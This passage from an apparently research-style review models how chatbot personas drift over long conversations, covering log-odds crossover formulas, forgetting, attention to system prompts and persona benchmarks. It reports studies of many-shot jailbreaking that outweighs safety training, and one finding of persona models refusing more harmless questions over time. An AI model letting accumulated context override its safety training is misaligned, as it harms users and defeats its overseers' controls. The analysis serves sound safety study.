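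When the triggers varied between sequences, a character alone did not determine whether the model should copy or rely on the global pairs. The model usually copied, but it tended to use the global prediction when the copied character was among the most likely global continuations. This is reasonable, because a common pair may appear by chance, while an unlikely pair is some evidence that the sequence has its own rule.

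A model can also use its context in more than one way. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers on three kinds of task in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). In the simplest, each sequence consists of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, each with its own proportions of colours. A *memorising* strategy compares the draws with the urns from training and predicts from those that match. A *generalising* strategy predicts from the counts of each colour drawn so far, with a small constant added to each count. These strategies correspond roughly to the topic mixture and the cache, respectively, of the older language models. The transformers' predictions closely matched a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions.

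Wurgaft and colleagues derived the weights from a trade-off between predictive accuracy and complexity. Memorising predicts the training data better, and this advantage counts for more as training goes on. But memorising is also more complex, since the network must store every urn, and networks tend to learn simple solutions first. With few urns, the network soon memorises, while with many it generalises for much longer. In between, it generalises at first and switches to memorising later, and wider networks switch more readily. The formula has only three fitted parameters, yet its weights correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with how far the transformers' behaviour leaned towards each strategy.

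This is good evidence for the third premise of the mixing account, that the weighting is learned because it improves prediction. However, the weight here is not λ, because both strategies use the context. The experiments also don't establish whether a chatbot relies more on generalising or memorising, since the great variety of pretraining text favours generalising but the large size of the networks favours memorising.

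### From Bayes' rule to a crossover point

Bigelow and colleagues treat a persona as a hypothesis and the context as evidence for or against it. Write c for the hypothesis that the replies should come from the persona, and c′ for the hypothesis that they should not. Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

p(c | context) / p(c′ | context) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(context | c) / p(context | c′)].

The first ratio on the right is the odds before any evidence. The second is how many times more probable the context would be if the persona were active. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds equal a starting value, b, plus the evidence. For a persona that post-training discourages, b is negative. If the context holds N independent examples that fit the persona equally well, each adds γ, so the evidence is γN.

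Real models gain less from each further example. Earlier work on very long prompts had found that a model's error on the nth example falls roughly in proportion to n^(−α), where α is between 0 and 1. Summing n^(−α) over N examples gives about N^(1−α)/(1−α), so Bigelow and colleagues replaced γN with γN^(1−α), absorbing the constant 1/(1−α) into γ. Bayes' rule does not require this discount; they added it to match how models behave. The discount depends on the number of examples and, unlike the decay in a cache, ignores their age.

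Activation steering supplies the last term. Suppose the model represents the persona as a direction in its internal activity, and the log-odds rise in a straight line as the activity moves that way. Pushing the activity by a strength m then adds a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the context contains. The full formula is

log-odds of the persona = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α).

(Activation capping, which keeps the activity within a range instead of shifting it by a set amount, does not reduce to the a·m term so neatly.) A probability of one half corresponds to log-odds of zero, so the model switches to the persona at

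N* = [−(b + a·m) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

With b = −4 (a starting probability of 1.8 percent), γ = 0.5, α = 0.3 and no steering, the evidence has to reach 4 for the crossover to occur. This requires N^0.7 = 8, or about 20 examples. If post-training lowers the prior by 1, to b = −5, N^0.7 has to reach 10 and the crossover moves to about 27 examples. Steering with a·m = −1 would have the same effect. Because later examples add less evidence, each further reduction in b delays the crossover by more examples. At b = −8, the crossover comes at about 52 examples, more than double the number needed at b = −4.

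The table compares these numbers with a linear mixture like the cache's. In the mixture, λ rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the first 40 examples, and the patterns in the context always favour the persona's answer.

| Examples in context | Log-odds formula, b = −4 | Log-odds formula, b = −5 | Linear mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 5 | 8% | 3% | 14% |
| 10 | 18% | 8% | 26% |
| 20 | 52% | 28% | 51% |
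| 40 | 93% | 83% | 100% |
| 80 | over 99% | over 99% | 100% |

In the linear mixture, every five examples add the same 12 percentage points until λ reaches 1. Under the log-odds formula, the same evidence has a larger effect near the crossover than far from it. One extra unit of log-odds raises the probability from 1.8 to 4.7 percent at the start, but from 50 to 73 percent at the crossover. A test early in a conversation could therefore find almost no drift in a model that is not far from switching. With these invented numbers the switch is still fairly gradual, since the probability rises from 10 percent at about the 6th example to 90 percent at about the 36th. A larger γ would make it steeper.

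The two forms also differ in how far context can raise the persona's probability. If λ stayed fixed at 0.2, no amount of consistent context could raise it above about 21 percent. The log-odds formula has no such ceiling, because enough consistent evidence overcomes any default as long as γ is above zero.

### How well the formula fits

The main experiments used three post-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half and "No" to the rest, so a model could not do well by always agreeing. The context held up to 128 such exchanges, with the persona's answer in every assistant turn. Bigelow and colleagues then asked a new question and recorded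 the probability of the persona's answer. They repeated this with 100 random contexts at each of 25 lengths and at many steering strengths, then averaged the results for each combination of length and strength. For each model and persona, they fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to 725 of these averages.

The correlation on held-out data was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For the crossover point, predictions and observations correlated at 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

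In each round of the held-out test, the researchers left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the missing ones. This did not test the formula on unfamiliar personas or on contexts longer than those it was fitted to. The curves also have long flat stretches near 0 and near 1, so any S-shaped curve that switches in about the right place will correlate well with them. The crossover is therefore a more demanding test, and the formula passes it too.

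It also held in other settings. On Llama-3.1-70B the correlation was again 0.98, though this larger model took on the personas after only a few examples, so its size did not make it more resistant. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the models already tended to express, such as an interest in science. It was 0.96 in a task where models had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, which took many more examples than the personas did.

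The formula fails under very strong steering, when answers move towards chance (50 percent) even after a long and consistent context. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The evidence for treating context as accumulating log-odds is therefore broader than the evidence for treating steering as a change of prior.

### Whether post-training removes a behaviour or lowers its prior

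Post-training could suppress a persona by lowering b, so that the persona needs more support from the context before it appears, or by reducing γ, so that even consistent examples no longer lead the model to it. The difference matters for safety because a long enough conversation can undo the first kind of suppression but not the second.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to tell the two apart. A scaling law is a formula for how performance changes with some quantity, here the number of examples n. Theirs gives each kind of behaviour a prior ρ, and uses P for the probability that each behaviour assigns to an example. With one behaviour that fits the examples (+) and one that doesn't (−), the odds after n examples are

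(ρ₊ / ρ₋) × (P₊ / P₋)^(K·n),

where K measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. The predicted probability of the next example is then an average over the two behaviours, weighted by these odds.

On a log scale, this is again a starting value plus evidence, but the evidence grows in proportion to n. Doubling the initial log-odds against a behaviour would therefore only double the number of examples needed to bring it back. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, with α = 0.3, it would multiply that number by about 2.7. How much a lower prior protects against the behaviour in a long conversation depends on which formula is right.

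Arora and colleagues first trained small models on artificial text from five different generators, so that they knew the true priors. They then fine-tuned the models on text from just one generator and fitted the law again. A little fine-tuning changed the priors greatly but left the models' knowledge of the other four kinds of text largely intact. More fine-tuning damaged that knowledge as well, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before the disfavoured behaviour stopped coming back. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, instead reduced the models' command of all five kinds of text, including the favoured one, and every law the researchers tried then fitted less well.

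The test on a real model compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Some prompts used many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and others used similar examples for three personality traits. Post-training had lowered the prior for the unsafe behaviours, but as the examples accumulated, the inferred probability of those behaviours levelled off near its maximum in both versions. Arora and colleagues conclude that post-training had changed the prior and left the underlying knowledge in place.

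If this holds for drift, it supports the view that a long chat outweighs safety training without erasing it.

The Bayesian law's fit cannot show that post-training changed a prior, because curves with no prior fit the data about as well. Across seven post-trained models, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.164 and 0.168 for two power laws. The Bayesian law's one clear success was in extrapolation on the small models. When the researchers fitted each law to the first 5 percent of a curve and predicted the rest, its error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the next best law.

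Llama 3.1 also dates from 2024, and Arora and colleagues suggest that its post-training may have been too small relative to its pretraining. In their small models, enough fine-tuning did suppress the unwanted behaviour. These experiments therefore don't rule out that much more post-training could reduce γ as well as b.

### From labelled examples to conversation

In the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, every exchange is equally good evidence for one persona. Ordinary conversation is much less tidy. Bayes' rule can handle this if each turn has its own weight:

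log-odds after T turns = b + w₁ + w₂ + … + w_T,

where w is the logarithm of how many times more probable that turn is with the persona than without it. When a user asks the ship's cook to convert cups to grams, w is close to zero, because people ask that of anyone. A reverie about the kitchen as a temple might have a weight of 0.5 for a mystical persona, and a joke at the mystic's expense might have a negative one. The yes-or-no experiments do not supply the values of w for ordinary messages, so the crossover formula can't yet say when a particular chat will turn.

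The source of the evidence also matters. In those experiments the persona's answers were in the assistant's own turns, which are the most direct evidence of how the assistant talks. A user's dreamy style is only indirect evidence about the assistant, through the tendency of people in written dialogue to often match each other's tone. A persona that takes over after 20 of its own answers might therefore need many more messages if only the user talks like it.

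A harder problem is that the model wrote its own replies, so it learns nothing new about the world by reading them. In a document by a doctor, the sentence "surgery is necessary" suggests that the writer has seen a scan. A chatbot that generates the same sentence has seen no scan, but because it was trained on human documents, it may continue as though the writer had seen one. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), a report on using sequence models to choose actions, calls such errors delusions. They arise only when a hidden factor, like the scan, influenced the actions in the training data. The report proposes training the model to treat its own actions as choices it made, and to learn only from what happens after them. According to the report, many uses would probably not suffer much from delusions.

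Personality is a plausible hidden factor. If a chatbot happens to make a contemptuous remark and then gives it a weight of 0.5 as evidence of its personality, it becomes more likely to make another, just as "beach" in the speech recogniser's cache makes another "beach" more likely.

A Bayesian predictor that reads its own output would not, on average, drift in any particular direction. Imagine an urn with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of red is two thirds after a red draw and one third after a blue draw, so the average is still one half. Over hundreds of draws, each urn settles at its own proportion of red, but the average across many urns remains one half. A Bayesian chatbot left to talk to itself could likewise become sarcastic in some conversations and solemn in others. A shift in the same direction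 across many conversations would require new information from outside, or a model that does not update by Bayes' rule.

### The objection that in-context learning is not Bayesian

The urn illustrates the *martingale property*. A predictor has this property if, given the items it has seen so far, its prediction for the next item equals its average prediction for any later item when it generates the items in between itself. Any Bayesian predictor has the property when the order of the items carries no information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested six models for it, including Llama-2-7B and GPT-4. In one experiment, they showed a model 50 tosses of a biased coin and had it generate 25 or 100 more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor over the shorter runs, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but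 more models fell outside it over the longer runs.

On random numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even over a short run, and GPT-3.5 deviated from Bayesian predictions under other settings. On invented patient records written in words, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Falck and colleagues had expected trouble in very long runs, so they mostly avoided them. A model with a 1 percent chance of losing track of the task at each item has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 items. In the coin experiments, the largest GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4, and they suspect that post-training is the cause. A theory of persona drift has to describe post-trained models reading long stretches of their own output, so the objection is strongest where the log-odds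 formula would be most useful.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in context. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. They guess that a run of answers shows the model how uncertain it is, and that a few answers are too few to show this. When they put five independently sampled answers in the prompt at the start, most of the early drift disappeared.

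This evidence suggests that the violation occurs mostly at the start. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. For persona drift, stable answers are only partly reassuring, because a model that moves away from its first answer and then stays at the new one has still drifted.

Another criticism is that transformers often change their predictions when examples are shuffled, even if the order carries no information, whereas a Bayesian predictor would not. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measure this effect as extra prediction error, but do not treat it as a refutation of the Bayesian account. They trace it to the positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each token's place in the sequence. The models' predictions were closer to those of a Bayesian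 predictor than to the raw frequencies in the examples, especially when there were few examples. In a conversation, sensitivity to order is often correct, since the meaning of "ignore what I just said" depends on where it appears. But this sensitivity does imply that a formula containing only the number of examples is incomplete.

*Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, attributes the conflicting results to the mixed nature of pretraining data and to the way researchers write their prompts, and infers that models may behave in a Bayesian way in some settings and not in others. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, and answer that it approximately is, given a preference for simple solutions and diminishing returns from data. Almost any learner looks Bayesian under suitably chosen assumptions, but this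 concern largely doesn't apply to their formula, because it also predicted results in training conditions that they had not used to fit it.

The mixing account requires only a default that acts as a starting value and context that adds to or subtracts from it, which is less than full Bayesian inference. The persona experiments support both for post-trained models up to 70 billion parameters. The martingale failures do undermine the reassuring conclusion drawn from the urn, because a model that violates the martingale property can drift in one direction on its own output alone.

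The fits also describe averages over 100 contexts, and Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits these averages better than it fits the raw data. A crossover at 20 examples therefore describes the average behavior over many conversations, and a single conversation may cross over well before or after that.

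## Forgetting and recency: whether drift keeps growing or levels off

In the crossover formula of Bigelow and colleagues, an example from 100 exchanges ago counts as much as the latest one, so enough consistent context overcomes any default. If old evidence loses influence, as old words do in a decaying cache, the accumulated evidence may stop growing before it outweighs the default. Someone who spends an evening with a chatbot might then see some drift in the first hour and very little after that.

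### How forgetting can cap drift

Suppose every turn adds the same amount of evidence for a new persona, e, measured in log-odds. Each turn also multiplies all the earlier evidence by ρ, a number between 0 and 1. After T turns the evidence adds up to

e + eρ + eρ² + … + eρ^(T−1) = e × (1 − ρ^T) / (1 − ρ).

As the conversation grows, ρ^T shrinks towards zero and the total approaches e/(1 − ρ). At that level, each turn adds as much evidence as forgetting removes. The persona takes over only if this limit is larger than the default's head start.

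Suppose the starting log-odds are −4, a probability of 1.8 percent, and e is 0.3. With ρ = 0.9, the evidence tends to 3, so the log-odds tend to −1 and the probability levels off at 27 percent. With ρ = 0.95, the evidence tends to 6, so the persona's probability passes one half after about 22 turns and levels off at 88 percent. It passes one half only if ρ is above 0.925, the value at which the evidence tends to 4 and offsets the starting log-odds.

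In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, γN^(1−α), the evidence also grows more and more slowly, but without limit. The table compares the rules. Its last column uses α = 0.3 and γ = 0.48, chosen so that the power law agrees with ρ = 0.95 at turn 10.

| Turn | No forgetting | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.9 | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 7% | 6% | 7% |
| 10 | 27% | 17% | 11% | 17% |
| 20 | 88% | 46% | 20% | 48% |
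| 40 | over 99% | 77% | 26% | 91% |
| 80 | over 99% | 87% | 27% | over 99% |

Forgetting limits the pull of the context, but it also weakens a system prompt, which appears only once. If the ship's cook prompt adds 6 units of log-odds to a default of −4, the chance of a reply in character starts at 88 percent. With ρ = 0.95 and no renewal of the prompt, that chance falls below one half after eight turns. But if each reply in the cook's voice adds 0.3, it replaces exactly what forgetting removes, and the chance stays at 88 percent. A persona can therefore outlast the influence of the prompt that created it, as long as the model keeps replying in character.

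Turns in real conversations do not all add the same evidence. In tests by Lu and colleagues, coding conversations generally stayed close to the Assistant persona, while conversations about therapy or philosophy often moved further from it as they continued. If older turns lose influence over time, a change of subject would also change the level at which drift settles.

### Measuring forgetting with coin flips

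Coin flips are convenient for measuring forgetting because a researcher can calculate the right answer at every step. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gave models a list of flip results in words and recorded the probability they assigned to heads on the next flip.

An ordinary Bayesian estimate of the probability of heads is the heads count divided by the total of heads and tails, with each count starting at a value that represents the prior. To allow for forgetting, Gupta and colleagues multiplied both counts by a constant before adding each new flip. This constant corresponds to ρ, but it applies per flip rather than per turn. After many flips the total count levels off at 1/(1 − ρ), so the latest flip has a weight of 1 − ρ in the estimate.

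The test sequence had 100 flips. The first 50 came from a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time, and the rest from one that lands heads 25 percent of the time. A learner that counted every flip equally would finish near 50 percent. The models adapted to the new coin faster than that, and a ρ below 1 described them better, in some cases almost perfectly. These are the fitted values for the three models that the researchers tested both before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training:

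| Model | ρ before instruction tuning | ρ after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the latest flip made up 12 percent of the estimate before tuning and 53 percent after. Gupta and colleagues suggest that tuned models switch behaviour more readily in response to new evidence. Only two of the three model pairs support this, since Mistral changed in the opposite direction.

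This is good evidence that models discount older examples, which a formula based only on the number of examples leaves out. The size of the discount is harder to interpret. The coin changed halfway, so a sensible learner would have favoured recent flips, and a coin that stayed the same might have given values of ρ closer to 1. A flip is also only a few words long, so the discount per flip can't be treated as a discount per turn. If ρ were 0.47 per turn, a system prompt would keep about half a percent of its influence after seven turns, and chatbots follow their instructions far better than that.

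The coin formula also multiplies the starting counts by ρ, so the prior fades along with the old flips. A chatbot's default is stored in its weights and should not fade this way. If it did, steady evidence for one persona would eventually override it at any value of ρ, so forgetting would not protect the default.

Gupta and colleagues also compared telling a model a coin's bias with showing it example flips. Every model started out biased towards heads. When the prompt stated the coin's true rate of heads, models without instruction tuning mostly stayed at around 60 to 80 percent heads. Tuned models did somewhat better, mainly for coins that always or never land heads. As few as three example flips improved the estimates considerably, but even 100 did not make them exact. If personas work similarly, a character demonstrated in the conversation influences the model more than one that the system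 prompt only describes.

All of these flips arrived in a single passage of text. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) instead gave seven models, with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, one flip per turn for 100 turns. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50 percent. The larger ones distinguished the coins more clearly but frequently overshot, moving towards 0 or 100 percent when the flips supported 25 or 75.

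Forgetting alone can't explain the overshoot. An average that favours recent flips varies more than a full count, but it still centres on the coin's true rate. Larger models seem to have treated a moderate tendency in the evidence as nearly certain. For drift, this would mean that a conversation that only moderately suggests a character could still push a model most of the way towards it.

Samanta and colleagues also put the same flips into one prompt. The smaller models' estimates then followed visibly different paths, though the difference was smaller in larger models. A discount fitted to a single passage is therefore an unreliable measure of how fast a model forgets across turns.

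### Attention to the system prompt

Researchers have also looked for forgetting inside the network. For each new token, an attention head's weights over the tokens in the context add up to one. If a head spread its weight evenly, a system prompt of P tokens would get P/(P + t) of it after t further tokens. This share would fall smoothly with every new token, whoever wrote it.

The plot that Li and colleagues published in 2024 does not fit this pattern. Its curve stays level within each reply but drops between turns. They offered a geometric explanation instead.

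The model represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers that gives a direction in a high-dimensional space. Earlier research found that these directions tend to lie in a narrow cone. An attention head multiplies the vectors of earlier tokens by a learned matrix and adds them together with positive weights. If the system prompt's tokens lie in one cone and the matrices never move a vector out of it, every sum the head produces also lies in that cone. Text that the model writes by itself would then stay near the prompt's directions, which would explain the level stretches.

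When a user's words point in other directions, the cone has to widen to include them. The system prompt then accounts for a smaller part of the cone, which would explain the drops between turns. Li and colleagues proved that if the user's tokens pointed in completely random directions, the cone would fill the whole space after roughly four tokens per dimension. For LLaMA2-70B, which has 8,192 dimensions, that is about 33,000 tokens, or eight times its context window of 4,096. Real messages are not random, so they also showed that when text adds only some new dimensions, each one can sharply reduce the prompt's share of the cone.

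The argument applies to an idealised transformer without feed-forward or normalisation layers. It tracks the size of a cone, which is related to attention only by intuition. The plot shows one head of LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations, while the tests that found drift used LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5. The link between attention decay and drift was a hypothesis in 2024, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* still described it as one in September 2026.

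*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) tested whether a prompt still affects a model's internal activity later in the text. Xiang gave each model, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, two different prompts, followed both with the same human-written text, and measured how much the model's internal activity still differed at later positions. Since the later text was identical, any remaining difference had to come from the prompt.

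The difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. In trained models, α was between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first few layers. At α = 0.6, a tenfold increase in distance leaves a quarter of the difference, whereas exponential decay leaves only a thousandth after ten half-lives. The difference faded at the same rate whether the two prompts were unrelated sentences or differed in one word, so a more distinctive prompt left a larger trace that faded just as fast.

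Xiang then raised the model's attention to the prompt enough to offset its shrinking share of the context. In the last layer of Pythia-160m, this lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25, while an equally strong boost to a stretch of later text lowered it only to 0.53. Tuning the boost separately for each head removed the decay but more than doubled perplexity, so the network was no longer working normally. Even so, these results are good evidence that the prompt fades in these models because newer text dilutes its share of attention.

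This supports the hypothesis of Li and colleagues but casts doubt on how they measured it. Dilution should continue while the model writes a reply, but their plot is level during that time. Xiang found that raw attention weights are misleading in trained models, which put much of their attention on the first token and on delimiters that carry no information specific to the prompt. One head's attention to the system prompt may therefore be a poor measure of the prompt's influence.

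Gupta and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between Llama-3.1-8B's attention to a block of flips and the accuracy of the model's estimate. This is weaker evidence against an effect of attention than it seems, because extra attention to a block could change the estimate without making it more accurate on average.

Xiang's exponents also bear on whether drift has a ceiling. If the evidence in a conversation faded with age in the same way, T turns would contribute a total of roughly T^(1−α)/(1−α). At α = 0.6, the total grows slowly but without limit, as T^0.4, like the formula of Bigelow and colleagues. Only an α above 1 would produce a ceiling. This is speculative, because Xiang measured differences in internal activity rather than log-odds, and used Wikipedia text of up to about 2,000 tokens rather than dialogue.

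A prompt can also influence later output through the text it has already shaped. Xiang let models write freely and trained a simple classifier to identify which of two prompts had started the text from a short stretch of it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in a detail, in wording or in genre. It could still distinguish prompts in different languages, with 81 percent accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84 percent for Pythia-160m, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

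The prompt's language had faded from the models' internal activity about as fast as anything else, but it persisted in their output because each sentence in a language makes the next one likely to be in the same language. The same process keeps the ship's cook in character, and probably explains how the agent Paul kept its persona for a turn after the software dropped the instruction. The process can also fail. In each scene, between 4 and 11 of Qwen's 32 runs switched language, mostly to Chinese, the model's dominant language, which looks like a small-scale return to the default.

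A model can stop following an earlier instruction even when it can still recall it. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could repeat instructions from earlier turns. It repeated them perfectly in 61 percent of cases and came close in most of the others, so poor memory could not explain most of its failures to follow them. In a privacy task, the attention plot showed that a model's attention was concentrated on the latest request, which invited a detailed answer, with little on an earlier instruction to keep the information secret.

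### The equilibrium model

Dongre and colleagues argue that drift settles at a stable level. At each turn they calculate D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the test model's predictions and GPT-4.1's, which is zero when the two are identical. They then fit a straight line to the change in D from one turn to the next:

ΔD = a + b × D + noise.

The average change in D is zero at D = −a/b, which they call the equilibrium. If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is above this value and rise when it is below. For Llama-3.1-8B, a is 29.2 and b is −1.43, so the equilibrium is 20.4. Every fitted value of b was negative, which they interpret as a restoring force that stops drift from growing.

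But a negative slope does not require any force. Imagine rolling a die once per turn. After a six, the next roll is usually lower, and after a one it is usually higher. If we plot the change against the current roll, the slope is −1 and the "equilibrium" is 3.5, the average roll. The line even explains half the variation in the changes, an R² of 0.5. Here are the fits from Dongre and colleagues for runs without reminders, with pure noise for comparison:

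| Series | Slope b | R² | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.05 | 0.49 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.43 | 0.72 | 20.4 |
| Independent random numbers | −1 | 0.5 | their average |

Two of the three fits have slopes of almost exactly −1, which is what noise would produce. At that slope, the divergence D on one turn doesn't help predict D on the next. A slope of −0.3, for example, would have been more interesting, because it would mean that D partly carries over between turns and returns gradually toward its average.

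The fits also use very little data. The rewriting task, in which users asked for edits that increasingly conflicted with the original instructions, ran for eight turns, which gives seven turn-to-turn changes. The reported rank correlations are all possible with seven data points, so each fit probably used seven. In a series that short, even a random walk, which has no tendency to return to any particular level, usually gives a negative slope.

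One fit contradicts the theory. With reminders of the goal, Llama-3.1-8B has a slope of −2.44, so a deviation of 1 above the equilibrium becomes 1.44 below it on the next turn and 2.09 above it on the turn after that. The swings keep growing and never settle, although the paper gives an equilibrium of 17.6.

Using another model as the reference also causes two problems. D does not measure any drift that GPT-4.1 shares, and the fitted equilibrium for GPT-4.1 itself is 1.8, even though Dongre and colleagues report elsewhere that its divergence from itself stayed below 0.05.

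In their data, divergence did not climb steadily in either the rewriting task or simulated customer-service conversations of about ten turns, which is evidence against rapid, runaway drift. But D stayed in a narrow band from the early turns on, whereas drift is still rising at turn 10 under every rule in the earlier table. Very fast forgetting could explain this, and it would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that the user's latest message predicts the persona of the reply. More likely, D mostly measured a constant difference between two models.

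### How long a conversation would settle it

The longer experiments were not designed to separate the forgetting rules. Ko and Geiping also had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns. When they converted the final messages into vectors that represent meaning, each model's messages formed their own cluster. Similar clusters appeared when they removed the assigned sides and when they repeated some runs with different random seeds. They describe the clusters as attractors, regions in which a model's conversations settle. But the endpoints would also cluster if all of a model's debates were still moving in the same direction at turn 20.

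*ContextEcho* covers a much longer range, up to 1,500 steps of a coding session. It measures how far a model's answers about itself differ from those it gives after filler text, and counts a gap of more than 0.30 as drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 at the first step, which is too early for gradual accumulation. Sonnet 4.6's gap was 0.04 through step 5 and 0.68 by step 25. Opus 4.1's gap stayed between -0.24 and 0.24. This could be because its gap has a ceiling below the threshold, or because the session gave it no evidence for another persona.

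The invented numbers in the earlier table suggest how many conversations and turns a proper test would need. At turn 20, the rule with ρ = 0.95 and the power law differ by less than two percentage points, so telling them apart would take about 4,000 conversations with one yes-or-no probe each. At turn 40 the gap is 14 points, and about 40 conversations would be enough. Forty turns is roughly three half-lives of the evidence at ρ = 0.95. If ρ were 0.99, three half-lives would be about 200 turns, so no test of fixed length can rule out a ceiling that drift would reach much later. Researchers should also record the log-odds where they can, because very different totals all correspond to probabilities over 99 percent.

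Pausing the evidence would give an answer sooner. Suppose a user pushes a model towards a persona for 20 turns and then asks neutral questions for 14. With ρ = 0.95, the probability of the persona falls from 46 percent to 11 percent. If only the number of examples matters, it stays at 48 percent. If evidence instead fades as a power of its age, with an exponent of 0.3, the probability falls from 48 percent to about 23 percent. The neutral questions would need careful design, because replies in the model's usual Assistant voice are themselves evidence for the default.

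The same experiment could compare many short turns with a few long ones of the same total length. If dilution causes forgetting, as in Xiang's experiments, the model should forget roughly the same amount in both cases. If Li and colleagues are right that attention drops mainly between turns, the model should forget more when there are more turns.

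## How assigned personas and instructions fade over a conversation

If old context loses influence, an instruction given only once, at the start of a conversation, should fade the most. It can be hard to tell what replaces it. *CoReflect* (2026), a framework for evaluating chatbots, includes a case in which a user asks for results in a standard table. The model complies at first but goes back to ordinary prose in a later turn, although the content is still correct. This looks like a return to the default, because nobody asked for prose. But if the user had been pasting in long paragraphs, the model might have been copying the user. A score for following the instruction would fall by the same amount in both cases, so it couldn't show which had happened.

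### Two chatbots in conversation

Measurement of this fading began with a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2024. They wrote 100 system prompts that each set a character, a language, an answer format, a rule for multiple-choice answers or some facts to remember. Each prompt comes with a probe question and a short program that scores the answer from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the probe question is about what a tourist might do in London, and the program estimates the probability that the answer is in French.

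Two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B then talked for eight rounds, one as the user and the other as the agent under test. Afterwards, the researchers replaced the user's message in each round with the probe and had the agent answer again from that point, so the probe never became part of the conversation. Across 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, the agent's average score on its own prompt fell over the rounds. GPT-3.5 followed its prompts better, but its score still fell by 10 percent.

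Li and colleagues also tested the agent with the probe for its partner's prompt, and its scores on that probe rose. An agent that was only losing its own instruction should end up answering as it would with no prompt. The default Assistant doesn't reply to an English question in French, so if the agent starts to do so after talking with a French-speaking partner, the change must have come from the conversation. The agent's falling score on its own probe fits drift toward either the default or the context, but its rising score on the partner's probe is evidence of drift toward the context.

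For some pairs of prompts, a higher score on the partner's probe may not show imitation. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the agent must reply in French and its partner must be joyful. The program that scores joy uses a list of English words, so an agent that slipped from French into ordinary, cheerful English would score higher without imitating its partner. To rule this out, we would need to know how the model scores on the partner's probe with no prompt of its own.

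In a further control, Li and colleagues left the partner's prompt empty and concluded that the partner's instruction did not cause the agent to lose its own. But a partner with no prompt talks like the default Assistant, so the result doesn't show whether the agent drifted toward its partner or toward the default.

### Fading towards the default

Luz de Araujo and colleagues show the return to the default more clearly, because their models answered fixed lists of questions and had no second chatbot to imitate. They assigned eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, to seven models. Some dialogues were interviews about the character. Others used requests real people had made to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon. Every dialogue ran for over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a large public collection.

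To measure drift, they cut each dialogue at ten points and attached test questions to each piece. They also rated the replies in the dialogues themselves for the character's knowledge, style and staying in character. All three ratings fell, and fell more in the dialogues made up of practical requests. The mixing account predicts this difference. A question about a favourite book prompts another reply in character, which reinforces the persona, while a reply to a request for a recipe is mostly recipe and reads much like the Assistant.

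Fading also made the models safer. At first, models with a persona complied with harmful requests more often than the same models without one, but as the dialogue went on, their refusal rate rose toward that of the models without a persona. An operator would call this drift, but it restored some of the behavior the models had learned in safety training.

In the interviews, models with a persona also refused more and more harmless questions, which doesn't fit with a return to the default. At the start they already refused more of these than the default did, so a return to it should have made such refusals rarer.

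### Measuring the distance between answers

Many personas are too complex for a program that checks for French. *SPASM* instead asks the model about itself. Its three probe questions concern the values that guide the character's decisions, how the character copes with stress, and what motivates the character at this stage of life. With E(A) as the vector for an answer A, drift at turn t is

drift = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(A_t)),

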